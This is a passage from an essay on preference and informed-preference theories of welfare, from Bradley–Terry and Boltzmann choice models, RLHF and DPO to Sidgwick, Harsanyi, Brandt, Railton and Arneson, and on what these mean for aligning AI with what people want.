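All this assumes that we know what she believes, as with the man who ordered fish. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. When it is obvious what people want, economists can instead infer beliefs from choices. A tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers have used players' choices of where to serve to estimate how they rate their chances. But we cannot work out both what someone wants and what she believes from behaviour alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring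 simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### From winning percentages to utilities

People are also inconsistent. If someone chooses tea nine times out of ten and coffee once, a model in which she always takes the option she ranks higher cannot explain why she chose coffee. Alignment researchers therefore use models that assign a probability to each choice.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published one in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Each item has a strength, which is a positive number w, and the probability that A beats B is

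P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A wins three times out of four.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a more general rule that also covers choices among more than two options. He assumed that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks tea three times as often as coffee, she will still do so when cocoa is also available. Each option then has a strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. Luce's assumption is the counterpart, for probabilities, of the context independence that rational choice theory requires of rankings.

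Strengths must be positive, whereas utilities can be any number. We can convert one into the other by writing each strength as an exponential, w(c) = exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the utility of option c. This gives the Boltzmann rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c)).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks what she ranks higher. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the option she ranks highest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning and alignment.

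With two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

β(U(A) − U(B)) = ln(P(A) / P(B)).

Suppose raters compare two chatbot answers and favour answer A in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so if we set β at 1, the gap in utility is ln 3, or about 1.10. We can infer only this gap, because the zero point is arbitrary, as it was for the nurse's three jobs. If we set β at 2, the gap is 0.55. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether a rater has a strong preference but chooses carelessly, or has a weaker one and chooses more carefully.

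The same percentage can also come from one rater's doubt or from disagreement among raters. Suppose A wins 300 of 400 comparisons. One rater may have made them all, changing her mind from one occasion to the next. Or a hundred raters may have made four each, with 75 choosing A every time and 25 choosing B every time. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases, although in the second it doesn't describe any of the raters. If we fitted the model to any one of those hundred raters, the gap would grow without limit, because no finite gap makes a choice certain.

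Economists interpret the same formula differently. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 model, each person always chooses the option she ranks highest, but her utility depends partly on things the economist cannot observe. If these unobserved parts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann rule. Ziebart and colleagues derived the rule by finding the most random pattern of behaviour that matched their observations. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains that this is equivalent to assuming people get a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should want such a bonus. The 25% who chose B could therefore have made mistakes, or they could have had good reasons that the model leaves out.

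### A machine that is unsure what people want

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell proposed a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot play a game together. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. If she knows that the robot is learning from her, she may do best by teaching it.

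In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet wants paperclips and staples, and a paperclip and a staple together are always worth a dollar to her. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to her and a staple 48. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign that she much prefers them and make 90 more, for a total of 92 × $0.52 = $47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is $51.00. So she makes one of each. An economist who didn't know about the robot would wrongly infer that she prefers one of each to two paperclips, but the robot can avoid this mistake because it expects her to be teaching it.

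In the same book, Russell proposes three principles for designing AI. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

The first principle is very close to the third thesis of preferentism, and the last is a broad form of revealed preference. But Russell's version is more careful than either label suggests. He counts anything a person might care about as a preference, including other people's lives and the distant future, and he devotes much of a chapter to people's mistakes and changes of mind. The machine's uncertainty also matters a good deal, because it gives the machine some reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, which a machine that was sure of its objective would not have. A person's attempt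 to stop the machine is evidence that it is doing something she does not want.

### Training on comparisons

Demonstrations are limited to what people can do, and people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips of a simulated robot and choose the one closer to what they wanted. They fitted a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, so that the chosen clips tended to get higher scores, and then trained the robot to score well. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip.

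Developers now apply this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. They fit the reward model by choosing the answer scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry rule. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The penalty weight determines how often the model gives the answer the minority prefers. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(gap / penalty weight). For the two chatbot answers, the gap is ln 3. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds are multiplied by 3, so a model that started out giving each answer equally often would give A three times out of four. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 3 to the power of 10, which is 59,049, and the quarter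 of raters who firmly preferred B would almost never see it. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but a method that treats 75% agreement as one person's moderate preference still tends toward giving everyone the majority's answer.

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could skip the separate reward model by using the same relation in reverse. If we know how much training has changed the odds between two answers, we can calculate the gap in reward that would make that change optimal. Developers can then substitute this gap into the Bradley–Terry rule and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This method, direct preference optimisation, simplifies the computation but keeps the same assumptions about the rater.

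### What comparisons leave out

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from English-speaking survey workers in 75 countries, who had written a few sentences in their own words on how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

People also meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought others would censor. They openly disagreed on other matters, such as how human-like the AI should be. About 15% mentioned this, and of these 57% wanted it to seem more human while 33% wanted the opposite. Many requests were conditional, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it.

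A choice between two answers records none of this. It leaves out the rater's reasons, including whether she was thinking of herself or of the public good, and she can't ask for something that neither answer offers. With enough comparisons, a reward model might learn some of these patterns, including conditional ones if the data cover the relevant requests. But it would have to infer from choices what the respondents had written down.

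The study's answers were short, averaging 40 words, and its question invited people to distinguish between contexts, which probably prompted some of the conditional requests. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that current methods must be failing to identify what people prefer, because language models still make things up even though users clearly want accuracy. That doesn't follow, because developers may know that users want accuracy and still not know how to achieve it.

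### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that most developers depend heavily on human feedback, but they also note that the companies disclose little. Nobody outside those companies can say what share of training human feedback accounts for. The published methods do show which parts of the older approach remain when developers use something other than human feedback.

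An AI model can replace the human raters who compare answers. In Constitutional AI, which the developer Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and chooses the one that better fits a written principle. These choices then train a reward model much as human choices would, and the rule that turns comparisons into scores can stay the same. People still choose the principles, and some developers now publish long constitutions for their models. Smart and colleagues found a growing tendency in the papers they surveyed to replace human raters with AI judges or simulated people, often because human raters are slow and expensive.

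For some tasks, a computer program can check the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding it when a mathematical answer was correct or code passed its tests. The model still learns to maximise a reward, but the reward doesn't represent anyone's ranking of the answers. In a later stage, DeepSeek used reward models based on human preferences for general requests that had no correct answer to check. If other developers do the same, preference data will become less important for mathematics and programming but remain important for tact, tone and advice, where people's values matter most.

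### How much did AI borrow from economics?

Smart and colleagues think alignment researchers took their picture of human values from economics, often without noticing. For their survey, they ranked 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 by citations and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. Of these papers, 90% treated values as measurable and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. Only 3% described values as an anthropologist would, as part of a particular way of life.

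The annotators often disagreed. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions range from 51.0% to 88.8% and average about 70%. The annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, and 84.2% of the time on whether it uses utility maximisation, so the figures of 82% for preferences and 87% for utility are fairly reliable for this sample. The finding that 79% of papers don't define values is less reliable, because agreement on that question was 75.1%. Agreement on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing was 51.0%, too low to support any conclusion. The sample also ends in 2024, before most of the work on automatically checked rewards.

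Even the reliable figures do not show where the ideas came from, or that researchers believe values are only preferences. In a 2022 paper, one of the four well-known works that every paper in the sample had to draw on, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI expressly deny that their method captures "human values" in any broad sense. They describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's raters and researchers.

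Some of the borrowing is well documented. Russell and Norvig took their standard of rationality from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and *Human Compatible* draws openly on Harsanyi's view that what is good for people depends on their own preferences. But Rawat and Rust say that the econometric and machine-learning versions of inverse reinforcement learning originated independently, despite their nearly identical mathematics. Rust helped create the econometric version, so he has more reason than most to claim that computer scientists borrowed it.

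The link between RLHF and revealed preference, which Smart and colleagues also assert, is weaker still. Bradley and Terry were statisticians and Luce was a psychologist. A shopper reveals a preference by spending money that she could have spent on something else, whereas a rater gives up nothing and usually judges answers meant for someone else. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, so a choice might mean only that one answer met those standards better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers treat such judgements as the raters' preferences, all things considered.

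A criticism of economics applies to AI only if it targets something the two have in common. Smart and colleagues complain that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested. Whether or not that is fair to economists, the Boltzmann rule doesn't require self-interest, and a rater who always chose the answer that was best for strangers would fit it as well as a selfish one. But the rule does require the odds between two answers to stay the same when a third is added. If people's choices don't work that way, a reward model built on the rule will misrepresent them, whether its designers took the rule from economics, psychology or physics.

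## Who is the rational, well-informed agent?

A system that perfectly predicted someone's choices would also predict their mistakes. Suppose a man reaches for a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned. He prefers to drink it, but he does not want the poison. If his welfare consists in getting what he prefers, then handing him the glass seems to be good for him. Philosophers who tie welfare to preferences need a way to avoid that conclusion.

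Their usual answer is that he would not want to drink if he knew what was in the glass. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, calls this idealisation. It replaces a person's actual preferences with those she would have under better conditions. The rational, well-informed agent is the person as she would be under those conditions.

Heathwood thinks we can explain such cases without idealising. He imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy that desire but frustrate others he already has, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so it would be bad for him on balance. Likewise, the man with the glass presumably wants to live. This reply works when acting on a mistaken desire would frustrate a person's other desires, but it is less convincing when the mistake is about the desired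 thing itself, as when someone longs for years to be famous and then finds fame empty.

A philosopher could also give up on preferences and say that some things are good for people whatever they prefer. The main argument against this comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes. Railton holds that what is good for someone must be something she would find attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that the motivations can be hypothetical as long as they are hers. Otherwise she might wonder why she should take any interest in her own good.

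### Sidgwick's forecast and Rawls's plan

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick started from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and raised several objections to it. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the illness but doesn't feel it in advance, so it has too little effect on what he wants. Something he wants may also disappoint him when he gets it, whatever its consequences. And a prudent man tries to stop wanting what he can't get, such as perfect health or great wealth, without thinking it any less good.

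Sidgwick defined the desirable as what a person would desire if they thought they could get it by their own action and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. To account for consequences as well, he described a person's good on the whole as what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the results of every course of action open to them.

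Sidgwick's person compares the possible lives as she is now, before any of them has changed her tastes. Sidgwick rejected the seemingly simpler test of waiting to see whether she regrets her choice, because some conduct changes what people want. A man who could have been something better may live until death "the life of a contented pig" and never regret it.

This definition involves only facts, including facts about what someone would want in other circumstances. Sidgwick accepted it as one intelligible meaning of "good", but he thought that, according to common sense, a person's calm desire for her own good has authority over her other desires. He preferred to define her good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and she considered only her own existence.

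In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole lives. A person's good depends on the long-term plan she would choose after careful reflection, which Rawls called deliberative rationality. Knowing all the relevant facts, she would imagine living out each plan and choose the one that best served her more fundamental desires. Someone who wants to be a surgeon, bring up five children and sail round the world might forecast each perfectly and still need to work out how they fit into one life. Heathwood points out that judging whole lives can give a different answer from adding up satisfied desires, because a person may prefer a life with less total satisfaction.

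### Harsanyi's true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi wanted an account of welfare for a utilitarian moral theory. Earlier utilitarians had measured welfare by pleasure, but Harsanyi observed that when he gives a friend a present, he mainly wants to please the friend, not himself. He instead based his theory on preference autonomy, the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

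The principle seems to rule out telling people that what they want is bad for them. Harsanyi answered that we can still say this if we mean that what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. He distinguished between manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

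Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, later called these informed preferences. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi acknowledged that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, although observability was part of what had attracted economists to preferences.

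Harsanyi took autonomy seriously, even in harder cases such as addiction. A drug addict may decide, after careful thought, that he would be better off without the drug, but still give in whenever he feels the urge. If he seems serious about stopping, for instance because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi counts the decision to stop as his informed preference. If the addict decides after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that too.

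Harsanyi also disregarded preferences that he considered spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Neither has to involve a false belief about the outside world, so excluding them goes further than giving the person more information.

Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice on moral grounds when adding up what is good for society, even if they would persist under full information. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person could not oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. This rule limits what others owe the sadist without implying that he is mistaken about what he wants. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major advance, but he didn't have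 one.

### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Ron wants to recover and is mistaken only about the means. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, asked whether Harsanyi meant to correct only preferences that rest on such mistakes or people's ultimate aims as well. Suppose an adult wants artistic achievement for its own sake, but acquired the desire as a child because she misunderstood what would please her parents. She is no longer trying to please anyone, so she has no mistake about means to correct.

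The philosopher Richard Brandt did want to correct such aims. He proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as a process in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the available information that could affect the desire. Brandt called this reflection value-free, because nobody tells her what is worth wanting. The would-be artist would go over the facts about her parents and her prospects, and we would see whether her desire faded.

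Brandt's method is supposed to undo accidents of learning. Harsanyi gives an example of such an accident, in which someone who had a bad teacher may later dislike a stranger with the same accent. Brandt's 1979 book, *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, treats a desire as rational if it persists through the therapy, whatever its object. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* contains the objection that this separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. A phobia that no amount of information could cure would presumably pass Brandt's test.

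Brandt also limited the information to logic, the science of the person's own day and other facts that public evidence supports. A smoker in 1900 could therefore have met Brandt's standard without learning that cigarettes cause lung cancer. If an account instead requires all the relevant facts, her informed preference would reflect the link to cancer even though nobody knew about it at the time.

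More information can create a new problem, because the person who has it may no longer resemble the person we want to help. Heathwood quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who did not like caviar. If Griffin fully appreciated caviar, he might want it, but giving it to him now would not benefit him. Similarly, a patient who knew everything about her illness would not want to see a doctor, but the actual patient badly needs one.

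Railton's solution was to make the informed self an adviser. Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes his thought experiment, in which an actual person, A, gains full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination and so becomes A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, given A's actual limitations. A+ can want A to see a doctor without wanting to see one himself, and can advise Griffin to leave the caviar alone. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton held that natural facts settle what is good for A, independently of anyone's opinion, including A's own.

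### Arneson's definition of welfare

The American philosopher Richard Arneson helped develop the informed-preference view, but he rejected desire theories of welfare in 1999 and is now known as a critic of them. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), he tried to decide what egalitarians should want people to have in equal amounts, and his answer required a measure of how well someone's life goes.

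He defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, weighted by their importance to the person, but he counted only some preferences. They must be for things she wants for their own sake, and they must be self-interested, meaning what she prefers insofar as she seeks her own advantage. They must also be the preferences she would have if she deliberated thoroughly with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning.

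Arneson counts only self-interested preferences, whereas Harsanyi included people's concern for others in their utility functions. Arneson's restriction avoids double counting, which *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* identifies as a fault in Harsanyi's approach. If a boy's happiness adds to the total once for him and again for each relative who wants him to be happy, a child with many relatives counts for more than an orphan. But it is hard to say which preferences are self-interested without already knowing what is good for the person.

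Arneson also addressed a version of Griffin's problem. Suppose a man enjoys cheap thrills but would prefer poetry if he deliberated perfectly. His first-best preferences are the ones he would have if deliberation could correct his actual preferences without effort or expense. His second-best preferences also take into account how strongly he would resist advice, how much effort and expense it would take to educate him out of his present tastes, and how likely anyone is to do so in his lifetime. If his tastes are fixed, a friend choosing the birthday present that is best for him should probably buy cheap wine rather than a volume of Shelley.

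Railton's adviser might well recommend the same present, but Arneson reaches it by having the man deliberate about his own stubbornness. This has the awkward result that a person's welfare depends partly on what other people are willing to teach him. If a school is about to offer him a good course on poetry, the Shelley may be the better present, and if the school closes, the wine may be better again, though the man has not changed.

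### Equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson thought justice can allow people to have unequal welfare. Two people with identical tastes, abilities and resources might gamble with each other for high stakes, leaving one rich and one poor. Or one person might look after her own interests while another, who could have done equally well, devotes himself to saving the whales. Nobody has necessarily done anything wrong in either case, and Arneson thought it would be inappropriate to insist on making the two equal again.

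He proposed equal opportunity for welfare instead. On his account, each person faces a decision tree at the start of adulthood. Each choice leads to possible outcomes with different probabilities, each outcome brings further choices, and every path through the tree is a possible life. We calculate how far each path can be expected to satisfy the person's second-best preferences. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best option has the same expected value, everyone's second-best option has the same expected value, and so on.

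Suppose Ann can train as a nurse, with an 80% chance of a life worth 50 to her and a 20% chance of one worth 20, or take a shop job that is certain to be worth 30. Ben can try to become a musician, with equal chances of a life worth 60 or 28 to him, or take a farm job that is certain to be worth 30. The expected value of nursing for Ann is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44, and the expected value of music for Ben is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 28 = 44. Their other options are both worth 30, so in this simplified case their decision trees are equivalent, even though the jobs are very different.

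Equivalent trees are not enough if Ben cannot understand his choices or lacks the willpower to carry them out. Arneson therefore required the options to be effectively equivalent. Options meet this condition if people are equally able to use them, if better options make up for lesser ability, or if people are themselves responsible for any remaining differences in ability. In a 1995 postscript he gave the example of guardrails at cliff edges, which do nothing for careful visitors but help to bring inattentive visitors' prospects closer to theirs.

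In the postscript, Arneson also corrected his 1989 claim that under equal opportunity, any inequality in how people's lives turn out is within their own control. Equal expected values leave room for bad luck, so Ann might choose sensibly, work hard and still end up with the life worth 20. He therefore described a stricter version in which everyone who behaves as prudently as we could reasonably expect reaches the same level of welfare.

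All these calculations assume that we can compare amounts of welfare between people, but Robbins had said no observation could establish such comparisons. Harsanyi argued that we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with her tastes and upbringing, and assuming that people's basic reactions are similar. He admitted that nobody can test this assumption directly. Arneson conceded that governments would seldom have the necessary information and might have to use people's resources as a rough proxy, but he thought we can often tell that some people face very grim prospects compared with others.

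### Why not resources or capabilities?

If resources are only a proxy, there should be cases where equal resources are plainly unfair. Arneson's example is Smith, who has the same tastes as Jones but needs expensive crutches. If both receive the same amount, Smith must spend most of his share on crutches, while Jones can spend his on what he wants to do.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who favoured equality of resources, replied that healthy legs and other talents are resources too. One way to equalise talents would be to give everyone an equal share in everybody's working time. Suppose a society has two people, a surgeon whose time is worth 90 and a porter whose time is worth 10. Each would then own shares worth 50. The porter could buy full control of his own time for 10 and have 40 left, but the surgeon could not afford full control of hers. Dworkin saw this problem and called it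 the slavery of the talented. Arneson argued that a welfare standard avoids it, because people do not choose to want control over their own lives, and a surgeon who could not have that control would have worse opportunities for welfare.

This does not refute every resource view. One reply is that people's labour is not the kind of resource that others should be able to own outright. Arneson mentioned this reply in a note but did not answer it.

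Amartya Sen also criticised resource standards, because people differ greatly in what they can do with the same resources. He proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. Arneson agreed with Sen's criticism and his emphasis on opportunity, but asked how to combine a person's countless capabilities into one measure. For example, being able to eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk made no difference to Arneson, because he had no wish to go there. He saw no way to decide which capabilities matter except by the person's informed preferences. Counting a capability as valuable when the person would not value it after full deliberation would require a perfectionist theory, which holds that some ways of living are better than others whatever people want. The lack of a complete measure troubled Sen much less, because he was willing to leave some comparisons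 unsettled.

Arneson qualified this argument in another note, where he wrote that a preference-based theory would seem to need an account of healthy preference formation that is not itself based on preferences. Developing a capability might then matter because it helps someone form her preferences well, even if she doesn't value the capability. This is a large concession, because it brings back some of the perfectionism he had objected to in Sen.

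Arneson also changed his mind about what to call his position. He had called it "distributive subjectivism", a phrase in the title of a 1990 paper listed in his *Description of Research*. In the 1995 postscript he described the same conception of welfare as objectivist, because a person's actual beliefs, desires and values do not settle how well off she is. Both names have some justification, since the preferences are in a sense her own but she can be wrong about them.

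### How the accounts differ

| Account | What it corrects | Whose preferences count | Judgement of ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Foresight and imagination | The person's own, with a perfect forecast | None in the factual version; his preferred version requires harmony with reason |
| Rawls | Facts, and how desires fit into a plan | The person's own, after deliberation | None |
| Harsanyi | Facts, logic and state of mind | The person's own, if informed | None for welfare; morality excludes antisocial ends |
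| Brandt | Available facts, logic and vividness | The person's own, after therapy | None, though therapy may remove some |
| Railton | Facts, imagination and powers of thought | The informed adviser's, for the actual person | None |
| Arneson | Facts, logic and mood | The person's own self-interested ones, allowing for the cost of change | None in the definition; his note on healthy preference formation may require some |

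Rawls accepted that if nobody judges people's ends, even a pointless one can be good for them. He imagined a gifted man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If the man would still choose this after full deliberation, Rawls held, it is his good. Some idealisers may hope that informed people would never want anything so pointless, or so cruel as torturing kittens, but Heathwood sees no reason why information must always prevent such desires.

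Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a proposal to build an AI system around a version of informed preferences for humanity as a whole. The choice of account would matter even for the care worker who turned down help applying for a senior post. Every account would correct her false belief about the pay. Sidgwick would also have her imagine the new job as if she thought she could get it, and Brandt would have her do so repeatedly, in case past refusals had left her with an aversion to applying. Railton's adviser might want her to try the job for a month, despite already knowing what it is like. If nobody was now likely to change her contentment with her present job, Arneson's second-best preferences might favour staying. And if she would stay only for the residents' sake, Harsanyi would count that preference as part of her utility, while Arneson would leave it out of her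 welfare.

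## Would a fully informed version of you be a good judge of your life?

The philosophers from Sidgwick to Arneson corrected different things in a person's preferences, but each used some better-informed version of her to determine what is good for her. Loeb explains that this is attractive because when someone learns more and her desires change, the change often looks like progress, and the new information seems to have caused it. Full-information accounts extend this from a few facts to all the relevant ones. Critics doubt that anyone could know so much about so many possible lives, and doubt that we should trust her judgement even if she did.

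How much these doubts matter depends on how we use the informed self's judgement. We might treat it as evidence of what is good for the actual person, much as a doctor's opinion is evidence of what is wrong with a patient. Or we might define the person's good as whatever the informed self would want, so that her wanting something makes it good. *Against Utilitarianism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observes that people who idealise preferences usually have the definition in mind. Her judgement can be useful evidence even if it is patchy, but if the definition gives no answer in some case, its defenders have to say that there is no fact about what is good for the person in that case.

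### Different ways to picture the same facts

Brandt asked the person to picture every relevant fact vividly and repeatedly. Velleman objected that this does not settle what she would then want. His argument is roughly this:

1. There is more than one vivid way to represent the same fact.
2. What a person wants after thinking about a fact can depend on how she represents it.
3. The facts themselves don't tell us which representation is the right one.
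4. So there may be no single answer to what she would want if she vividly represented all the facts.

Suppose a man with a worn-out knee is deciding whether to have it replaced. He could study the success rates, watch a film of a surgeon sawing through bone, or read the diary of a patient who went hiking a year later. All three are accurate, but each may leave him wanting something different. The care worker had the same trouble. She liked the senior post when it was described as leading a team, but not when it was described as leaving her residents.

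Brandt could reply that the man should use all three, many times and in different orders. If his preference settles, there is an answer after all, and if it never does, perhaps neither choice is better for him. This is a good reply for many ordinary decisions, but some vivid pictures seem to make people's preferences worse. A man who kept imagining what was going on in his friends' stomachs might never want to have dinner with them again. We would like to leave that picture out because it draws his attention to something that doesn't matter, but the reflection Brandt describes is supposed to be value-free, so it can't rely on a view about what matters.

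Velleman's objection is therefore a serious problem for the definition. For someone who uses informed preferences only as evidence, it is a reason to try several descriptions and to trust a preference less if it changes with the description.

### Knowing many lives from the inside

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. To rank the lives open to her, a person has to know what each would be like to live. Reports are not always enough, since someone deaf from birth can learn a lot about music without knowing what it is like to hear it. So the informed person needs something like first-hand experience of every life.

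A fully informed version of you might live each of your possible lives one after another and remember them all. But some lives feel as they do partly because of what the person living them doesn't know. Sobel's example is an Amish person who is unaware of what the rest of society has to offer. Someone who has already spent a lifetime as a film director can't find out what the Amish person's life is like, because she would bring her memories with her.

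We could instead erase her memory before each life and give all the memories back at the end. She would then know the Amish life from the inside, but she would also remember hundreds of other lives, including some in which she was devout and others in which she despised religion. It is unclear which outlook she should use to compare them. The shock might drive her mad. Even if it didn't, she might see any ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, so her advice to the actual person could be bleak. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits full information removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

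The best reply is to require less than full information. A woman who grew up in a strict religious community and left at thirty can't recover her old innocence, but she remembers enough to compare the two lives, and we would take her opinion seriously. Someone choosing between two jobs needs to know about those jobs but doesn't have to experience being a monk.

The difficulty is deciding how much information is enough. If we stop at what science knows today, we repeat Brandt's problem with the smoker in 1900, whose informed preference took no account of lung cancer. If we include whatever would change the person's mind, we have to know how she would react to the information we were hoping to leave out. If we include whatever bears on her good, we rely on the idea we were trying to define. None of this matters much to someone who wants evidence of a person's good rather than a definition of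 it, because every judge we consult has limited information, and we can still tell that some know more than others. Arneson's friend could choose between cheap wine and a volume of Shelley without anyone's memory being erased, so the problem is also less serious for small choices like that one than for whole lives.

### Why should her verdict count for me?

Rosati (1995) asked whether a person who had somehow taken in all the information would still be someone whose opinion settles what is good for her actual self. Our ability to appreciate a life depends on our character as well as on the facts we know. A shy man who loves his garden can't fully appreciate a life of polar exploration unless he acquires some taste for danger and for long stretches without company. By the time he has done the same for every other life, he may have little left of the character he began with, and he may find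 gardening dull. The actual man could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different from him should determine what is good for him.

Railton's adviser doesn't avoid the objection. Making the informed self an adviser deals with differences between her situation and the actual person's, but Rosati's concern is with the standards the adviser uses. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based accounts is that the goals we use to evaluate someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. If the adviser has acquired alien goals, the account loses the feature that made it attractive. Murphy compares this to Ronald Dworkin's question about why Rawls's imaginary social contract, an agreement that people would have made, should bind those who never made it.

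A defender can answer that we often have good reason to listen to a better-informed version of ourselves. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If she learned that it would be nothing like the marriage she imagines and changed her mind, she would hardly complain that a stranger had overruled her. But the example only justifies telling her about the marriage. It gives us no reason to think that her judgement would improve further if she also learned what it is like to be an Amish farmer and an explorer, so it supports the accounts that require only limited information.

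Advice also has to be something the actual person can use. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. Whether a desire is rational for me depends partly on how I could come to have it, and therefore on what my informed self could reliably convey to me. Suppose she knows from experience that I would love diving, but no description could get this across, and everything I know gives me reason to be afraid. Then she may not be able to reasonably want me to want to dive, even though diving might be very good for me. If so, her advice can differ from what is good for me.

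Rosati's objection is mainly to the definition. If we treat the adviser's opinion only as evidence, it just needs to be reliable, and a doctor's opinion can be reliable even if she has never shared her patient's tastes. But we would then need an independent reason to think the adviser reliable, which the definition was meant to make unnecessary.

### The man who counts blades of grass

Even if the fully informed person existed and had the right to speak for us, she might want something worthless. Rawls's gifted man, for example, might still choose to count blades of grass when fully informed, and many people cannot believe that this is the best life for him.

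Rawls's conclusion is easier to accept if a life can be good for the person who lives it and still be poor in other ways, just as it can be good for him and morally bad. The man may be content, and the loss to mathematics may be what bothers us. It is also hard to imagine a clever person who has thought hard about all the alternatives and still prefers counting blades of grass, so when we judge that his life is going badly, we may be assuming without realizing it that he is lonely or compulsive.

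These points weaken the example but don't defeat it. If real people don't spend their lives counting blades of grass, that is because of how human psychology happens to work, and an account of what is good for us should help explain why we are fortunate to have that psychology. Still, the grass counter does little to undermine informed preferences as evidence of what is good for people. He was invented to be an exception, and asking most people what they want once they understand their options is a fairly good way to learn what would be good for them.

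### Doing without the informed person

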